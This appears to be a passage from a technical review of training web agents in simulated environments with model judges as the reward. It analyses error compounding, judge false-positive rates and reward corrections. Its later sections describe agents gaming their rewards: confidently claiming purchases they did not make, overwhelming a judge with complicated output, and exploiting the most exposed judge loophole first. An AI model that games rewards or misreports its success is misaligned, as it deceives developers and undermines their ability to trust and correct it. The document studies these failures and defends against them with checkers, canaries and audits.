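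The WebArena-Lite result is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper's text gives success rates above 30%, but no agent in its results table exceeds 14.5%. Its agents that practised on WebArena's real sites are also a weak baseline. WebRL trained a Llama model of the same size on those sites and reached at least 38.8% on this benchmark.

### How errors add up

If each predicted page is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a path of $n$ pages is entirely right with probability $p^n$:

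| Chance that each page is right | 5 pages | 10 pages | 30 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 79% | 31% | 9% | under 0.1% |

One error often causes another, because the world model predicts the next page from the one containing the error. If a predicted page leaves out that the cable is black, every later page may show a white one.

DynaWeb's measurements fit this pattern. When an action altered only part of a page, its world model matched the true change 97% of the time. About 36% of actions opened a substantially different page, and 12% of the predictions for those actions were completely wrong. Together these rates imply that about 94% of single predictions avoid a serious error, as do about 73% of five-step attempts and 54% of ten-step attempts. The agent learned best from imagined attempts of four or five steps. Shorter ones ended before the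 agent could complete anything, and longer ones contained too many invented details. Starting some attempts halfway through a task lets the agent practise the later steps without simulating the earlier ones.

An attempt can succeed even when the simulator gets some pages wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained a world model that predicted 79% of WebShop's pages exactly. They had seven agents shop inside it, then replayed the same actions in the real WebShop. The replayed actions succeeded 20.1% of the time on average, compared with 30.2% when the agents used the real shop directly. The replayed success rate was therefore about two-thirds of the direct one, far more than the table would suggest for long paths. In ALFWorld, where the world model was over 99% accurate, the ratio was 96%.

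Some errors in a predicted page matter more than others. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes a predicted WebShop page that reproduces most of the real one but omits the product the agent needs. The page would score highly on text similarity, although the agent can't complete the task from it. The paper proposes training world models on whether the agent would make the same choice on the predicted page as on the real one.

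Reinforcement learning also makes a simulator's errors more likely to matter, because it favours whatever works in the simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if one way of behaving scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. Suppose the simulated shop always adds a white cable, whatever colour the agent has selected. Skipping the colour menu then looks better than using it, since it saves a step. The paper proves that when an agent can vary its behaviour continuously, some such reversal is essentially unavoidable unless the simulator ranks every behaviour correctly. The proof doesn't show that training will find the reversal. The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out reversals above a chosen size.

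### When the page and the reward are both guesses

In DynaWeb and DreamGym, a model generates the pages used to judge an attempt, so the verdict can be wrong even when the judge reads the page correctly. For example, if the task calls for a white cable and the simulated cart shows one where the real cart would hold a black cable, the judge will pass the attempt. On a real site, a judge can still misread the page, but the page shows the actual result.

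If 20 of 100 simulated attempts would succeed in the real shop, a judge that passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures will pass 18 successes and 8 failures when the simulator is perfect, so its precision is 69%. If the simulator wrongly shows a successful ending for 16 of the 80 failures, the judge still passes the 18 successes, but it also passes about 14 of those 16 failures and 6 of the other 64. Its precision falls to about 46%, although it is no worse at reading pages.

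Simulators do seem to err in the agent's favour. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that WebWorld tends to produce overly optimistic outcomes for the agent's actions. Errors in stored data are even harder to notice. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) asked seven leading models to simulate software tools, giving them the current records and the program code. When an action changed the records, the models predicted all the changes correctly only 10% to 23% of the time. When four of the models got an update involving three or more changes wrong, each still gave the agent exactly the right message at least half the time. The test was strict, since it counted an unpredictable timestamp as an error and the models answered without extended reasoning. Still, a simulated shop could easily report "added to cart" and then store the wrong cart contents.

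One model can both simulate the environment and score the agent's attempts if the environment is simple enough. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Simia-RL that does this for office software. Agents trained this way did better on a test of office tasks than agents trained in the real software, possibly because the simulated responses were more consistent. However, according to the survey, the simulator's responses become less realistic as the agent reaches situations missing from the simulator's training data.

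Occasional real attempts can reveal that drift. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) scores a small fraction of attempts twice, once with a world model and once by running them. It uses these pairs of scores to estimate how far off the simulated scores are, corrects the remaining scores, and updates the correction throughout training. The method is for agents that do research, where a program can compute the true score. A web version would need a checker or a reliable judge for the real attempts, and a site where the agent could make them safely.

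## What wrong rewards do to training

When a judge marks a failed attempt as a success, training makes the agent more likely to repeat the failure. Random mistakes of this kind mostly slow learning. Consistent mistakes do more harm, because reinforcement learning makes the agent do more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

### How many failures get through a filter

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts, of which 1,000 succeed, and a developer keeps as demonstrations only the attempts that a judge passes. When Rosset and colleagues compared judges with Microsoft's expert labels, the WebVoyager judge missed 24% of the successes and passed 45% of the failures. At those rates, it would keep 760 successes (1,000 × 0.76) and 4,050 failures (9,000 × 0.45), so only 16% of the 4,810 demonstrations would be successes.

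The table repeats the calculation for the other two judges, and for an agent that succeeds half the time:

| Judge | Agent's real success rate | Successes kept | Failures kept | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | 10% | 760 | 4,050 | 16% |
| WebJudge | 10% | 670 | 1,980 | 25% |
| Universal Verifier | 10% | 680 | 90 | 88% |
| WebVoyager judge | 50% | 3,800 | 2,250 | 63% |
| WebJudge | 50% | 3,350 | 1,100 | 75% |
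| Universal Verifier | 50% | 3,400 | 50 | 99% |

A judge's mistakes do the most harm when the agent is weak, because more of its attempts are failures that the judge could pass by mistake. Keeping only the attempts a judge passes multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by a fixed number, the share of successes it passes divided by the share of failures it passes. That number is 1.7 for the WebVoyager judge, 3.0 for WebJudge and 68 for the Universal Verifier. An agent with a 10% success rate starts with one success for every nine failures, so even tripling the ratio, as WebJudge does, leaves three failures for every success.

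The 88% figure is fragile. The published rates imply that only about 60 of the 140 attempts in that set failed, so a false positive rate of 0.01 means the verifier wrongly passed at most one. With its rates on the Browserbase set (0.08 for false positives and 0.31 for false negatives), the genuine share falls to 49% for the weak agent and 90% for the stronger one.

A stricter verifier requires few extra attempts by comparison. To collect 1,000 genuine successes from the weak agent, a developer would need about 14,700 attempts with the Universal Verifier and 13,200 with the WebVoyager judge, a difference of about 12%.

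A failed demonstration still has some value, since most of its steps may be sensible. Lù and Reddy's student model improved when they trained it on every attempt, including failures, though it improved more when they trained it on only the filtered attempts. The harm from failures depends on what they have in common. If each goes wrong differently, the student sees no single mistake often enough to learn it well. But if many share a mistake, such as a third of them putting a black cable in the cart, the student learns to repeat it.

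### Treating the judge as a noisy measurement

In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict is the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) treats this verdict as a noisy measurement of whether an attempt succeeded. Let $r^*$ be 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let $\tilde r$ be the judge's verdict. Let $e_+$ and $e_-$ be the judge's false negative and false positive rates, respectively.

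A failed attempt then earns $e_-$ on average, and a successful one earns $1 - e_+$. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = e_- + (1 - e_+ - e_-)\,r^*.$$

Write $D$ for $1 - e_+ - e_-$, the difference between the two averages. Solving for $r^*$ gives a corrected reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_-}{D}.$$

With WebJudge's rates, $D$ is 1 − 0.33 − 0.22 = 0.45. A pass gets a reward of (1 − 0.22)/0.45 = 1.73, and a rejection gets −0.22/0.45 = −0.49. The average reward is 0.67 × 1.73 − 0.33 × 0.49 = 1 for a real success and 0.22 × 1.73 − 0.78 × 0.49 = 0 for a real failure. The correction is right on average but doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. A failure that WebJudge passes now gets 1.73 instead of 1.

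Sumyk and Kosovan tested this on desktop tasks with an agent called UI-TARS. Their judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. They wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux and set aside a third of them to measure the judge's error rates against true success labels, so the method needs some labelled attempts before training starts. The success rates, in per cent, were:

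| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| One agent for all systems, raw verdicts | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| One agent for all systems, corrected rewards | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| One agent per system, raw verdicts | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| One agent per system, corrected rewards | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

With a separate agent for each system, corrected rewards beat raw verdicts by an average of 5.1 points. On OSWorld, however, raw verdicts had already raised the score from 28.3% to 41.8%, and the correction added only 1.4 points. The raw verdicts helped this much even though the Linux judge's published results imply that it missed about half of the successes and passed a quarter of the failures.

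### Where could the correction's gain come from?

With GRPO, this correction would do nothing, because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. Subtracting $e_-$ from every reward lowers the mean by the same amount, and dividing every reward by $D$ shrinks or stretches the standard deviation by the same factor, so both changes cancel:

$$\frac{\hat r_i - \text{mean}(\hat r)}{\text{std}(\hat r)} = \frac{\tilde r_i - \text{mean}(\tilde r)}{\text{std}(\tilde r)}.$$

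For example, if WebJudge passes four of eight attempts, the advantages are 1 and −1 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.73 and −0.49. This holds whenever $D$ is positive and the error rates are the same for every attempt in the group.

Sumyk and Kosovan instead used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In PPO, a second model, the critic, learns to predict the reward, and the advantage depends on how far the actual reward exceeds the prediction. Once the critic has adjusted to the corrected rewards, subtracting $e_-$ makes no difference either. Dividing by $D$ makes the advantages larger, which acts much like a higher learning rate unless the software rescales them. Until the critic adjusts, a rejected attempt gets a negative reward instead of 0, which pushes the agent away from it more strongly.

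The results don't suggest that the correction gave the agent better information. The gain was largest with one agent per system, where the correction should matter least because it applies the same formula to every attempt in a run. With one agent for all three systems, the correction could at least rebalance them, but the average gain was only 1.6 points. Larger updates could explain part of the improvement. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that the correction changes the scale of the advantages and can affect PPO in practice. Chance could also explain part of it, since the table gives one score per setting.

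### Random errors slow learning down

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what constant error rates do to GRPO. On average, the advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by

$$\frac{1 - e_+ - e_-}{\sigma} = \frac{D}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts. If $D$ is positive, training favours successes, and in their model the agent eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect judge. If $D$ is zero, the agent learns nothing. If $D$ is negative, the judge passes failures more often than successes, and training makes the agent worse.

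All three web judges have a positive $D$, but the signal they give a weak agent differs greatly. At a 10% success rate, the gap is 3.33 with a perfect judge, 2.51 with the Universal Verifier, 1.02 with WebJudge and 0.62 with the WebVoyager judge. The agent would therefore learn about a fifth as fast from the WebVoyager judge as from a perfect one, at least at first.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to write Python. The model's accuracy rose when $D$ was positive and fell when $D$ was negative. This confirms the theory for the kind of error it assumes, in which the reward flips at random regardless of what the model wrote.

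*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examines a well-known result in which a model learned mathematics almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After Zhu and Kang removed those, a model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 8–10% lower than one trained on correct answers, and about the same as one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

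Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes that people had made. In a sample of 600 questions that ask for a database query, 372 had errors, which they corrected by hand. Across five models, training on the original questions gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. A correction built on a noise model like Sumyk and Kosovan's didn't consistently beat plain GRPO on these questions. It didn't on mathematics problems with half of the reference answers wrong either, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates there.

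The two papers are compatible because an average error rate can hide tasks where the checker rewards wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose the checker for our cable task stores an outdated product number. It always rejects the right cable and always accepts the old one, so $D$ is −1 for that task. If one task in ten has this fault and the rest have perfect checkers, the average $D$ is 0.8, which looks safe. The agent will still learn the wrong answer to a tenth of its tasks, and more attempts will only make it give those wrong answers more consistently.

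Wrong answers can also be easier to learn than right ones. Zhu and Kang rewarded a model for wrong mathematics answers taken from its own output, which it already tended to produce. Its average reward was 149% higher than when it was rewarded for correct answers, although it learned less. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence that training is working.

### When training changes the error rate

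An agent can also raise a judge's error rate by changing its own behaviour. Suppose a judge passes 90% of real successes and only 5% of ordinary failures, but 90% of failures in which the agent confidently claims to have bought the right cable. At first the agent rarely makes such claims. Each one earns a reward, however, so training makes them more common. In 100 attempts, the numbers might change like this:

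| | Before training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 20 | 20 |
| Failures with a confident false claim | 4 | 60 |
| Other failures | 76 | 20 |
| Attempts the judge passes | 25 | 73 |
| False positive rate | 9% | 69% |

The judge's average reward nearly triples, although its standard stays the same and the agent buys the right cable no more often than before. A developer who measured the judge's false positive rate before training would still be correcting for 9%. Sumyk and Kosovan list this as a limit of their method, because an improving agent visits different screens, which may change the judge's error rates.

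*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) shows the same divergence in a nut-assembly task where a vision-language model supplied the reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The researchers could see this only because the environment also recorded true success.

This kind of reward hacking has also appeared in digital tasks. In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for digital assistants, an agent learned to fill its outputs with complicated material that overwhelmed the model judge. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on the same tasks and found substantially more reward hacking in the one trained with reinforcement learning.

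The same thing can happen without any change to a model's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes software that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions and kept whichever version agreed best with reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's answers, so it recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 each time. That default happened to be closer to the average human score, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the software accepted the broken judge as an improvement.

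### Which weakness an agent finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses that an agent never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer could predict the first one. An agent can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it, so they multiplied the two rates:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}.$$

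Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat p$ is how often the untrained model produces the trick, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A trick that is accepted 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers is rewarded 0.7 times per step.

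Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems with a model judge as the only source of reward. They used seven judges and 14 known kinds of empty or misleading answers. The model began exploiting its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first trick it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

A judge's accuracy on normal answers poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. A fine-tuned judge graded the model's normal answers with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the original judge. On hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one, because the fine-tuned judge accepted several of the tricks far more often.

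Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When most honest answers fail, a trick that passes may receive the only reward in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. The advantage of an accepted trick was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. Web agents that rarely succeed are therefore at risk of exploitation, for much the same reason that filtering works poorly for them.

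These experiments made exploitation more likely than it would normally be. The original model produced the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it on examples containing them. Without those examples, it exploited nothing in 300 training steps. Web agents may not need such examples, because false claims of success already appeared in the tests of judges described earlier.

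A developer could do the same calculation for a web agent before training. Suppose people label 1,000 attempts and find 200 false claims of success and 20 unrequested purchases. If the judge passes 30% of the false claims and 90% of the purchases, it would reward 60 false claims and 18 purchases. The developer should deal with the false claims first, even though the judge is much worse at spotting the purchases.

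### Blocking tricks and retraining the judge

Blocking a trick does not always stop the model from exploiting the reward. Gaia2 stopped the exploitation in later experiments by adding a general check on the style of the agent's outputs. Lyu and colleagues blocked the first trick exploited in two of their runs, but the model began exploiting a different one only 10 and 20 steps later. Gaia2's check may have kept working because it covered a broad kind of output rather than one pattern.

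A broader response is to retrain the judge on the agent's current attempts. WebRL already trains its own judge, so a developer could add newly labelled attempts to that judge's training data after each phase. Two findings strongly support this. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of learned judges, reports that many become less accurate when the tasks or the answer format change. Lyu and colleagues also found that exposure measured before training predicts only the first trick the model exploits. In three runs for which they had planted just two tricks in the model's earlier training, the model began exploiting the second trick 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first. By the end of each run the second had replaced the first, although its low initial exposure had made it look unimportant.

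Direct evidence that retraining the judge solves the problem is harder to find. Retraining also requires new labels, and if the old judge supplies them, the new judge will learn to accept the same false claims. People or checkers would have to label at least some of the recent attempts, especially those the old judge passed.

Scoring individual steps doesn't avoid the problem. Liu and colleagues conclude that step scores often help when choosing among answers, but can lead to severe reward hacking in online reinforcement learning, where rewarding the final outcome sometimes works better.

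### Demanding evidence

Judges that rely on the agent's own account are easy to mislead. The Universal Verifier and VeriCUA both look for evidence beyond that account, and both had lower false positive rates than simpler judges. Neither result shows what happens when an agent trains against such a judge for a long time.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, trained an agent with different judges. Their own judge starts with a general rubric for the type of task, such as deleting something or looking up information, and adds at most two requirements from the instruction. In one example, the agent had to set a code editor's line length to 50 but changed a related setting to 50 instead. Judges that only checked for the number passed the attempt, while the new judge detected the wrong setting.

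Training with this judge raised an 8-billion-parameter phone agent's success rate from 19.70% to 23.93%, a larger gain than with any other judge compared. On 1,409 recorded attempts, the judge had an average precision of 86.8% and recall of 86.5%. Another judge, OS-Themis, had slightly higher precision, at 88.0%, but recall of only 75.5%. A judge for reinforcement learning therefore shouldn't be chosen on precision alone, since $D$ falls just as much when the judge misses more successes as when it passes more failures.

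Some reward hacking leaves no clear trace in the agent's recorded trajectory. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, trajectory and official result for 40 attempts and asked whether each involved reward hacking. The model missed 65% of the real cases and flagged 62.5% of the honest attempts, which is worse than guessing. The sample is small and another model might do better, but the paper plausibly explains that a trajectory shows what the agent did, while detecting a hack may also require the grader's code and a log of what the agent's actions changed.

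### Checkers and human audits

A checker can test facts that don't depend on what the agent says. If the database has a black cable in the cart, the attempt fails whatever the agent claims. Hu and colleagues describe a trend towards combining rewards, using fixed rules for what a program can test and a model for the rest.

The benefit depends on the two parts making different mistakes. Suppose a developer keeps only attempts that pass both WebJudge and a second test with the same error rates. If their errors were independent, 45% of successes and just under 5% of failures would pass both. For the agent that succeeds 10% of the time, the share of demonstrations that are genuine successes would rise from 25% to 51%. If the second test is another model reading the same screenshots, it will make many of the same mistakes and the gain will be much smaller.

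In Wahi's systems, a model's approval can't overrule a failed fixed check. He also keeps a set of test cases that the optimising software never sees, and adds "canary" cases that no honest agent can pass. A canary for a web agent might ask it to buy a cable that the shop doesn't sell, and treat any report of a successful purchase as a warning. His evidence comes from months of running such systems on contracts, compliance documents and code. He caught real failures this way, including a 100% pass rate when the true rate was 68%, but he did not run a controlled comparison.

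Checkers also have weaknesses. An agent could pass the early cable checker by adding every cable in the shop. People who build training tasks told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking is still their most important measure of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

Human audits can catch what both miss. It is most useful to audit a random sample of the attempts the judge passed, because those attempts shape the agent. If people check 200 of them and find 160 real successes, the judge's precision is probably between 74% and 85%. Repeating the audit after each phase of training would show whether precision is falling. At two labels per attempt, ten such audits would take 4,000 labels, while grading every attempt in the 64,000-attempt training run considered earlier would take at least 128,000.

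The auditors need good evidence too. In the Browserbase test, annotators working alone passed attempts that they later rejected when the verifier pointed out a specific fault. Auditors who see only the final page and the agent's summary could approve the same false claims that misled the judge.
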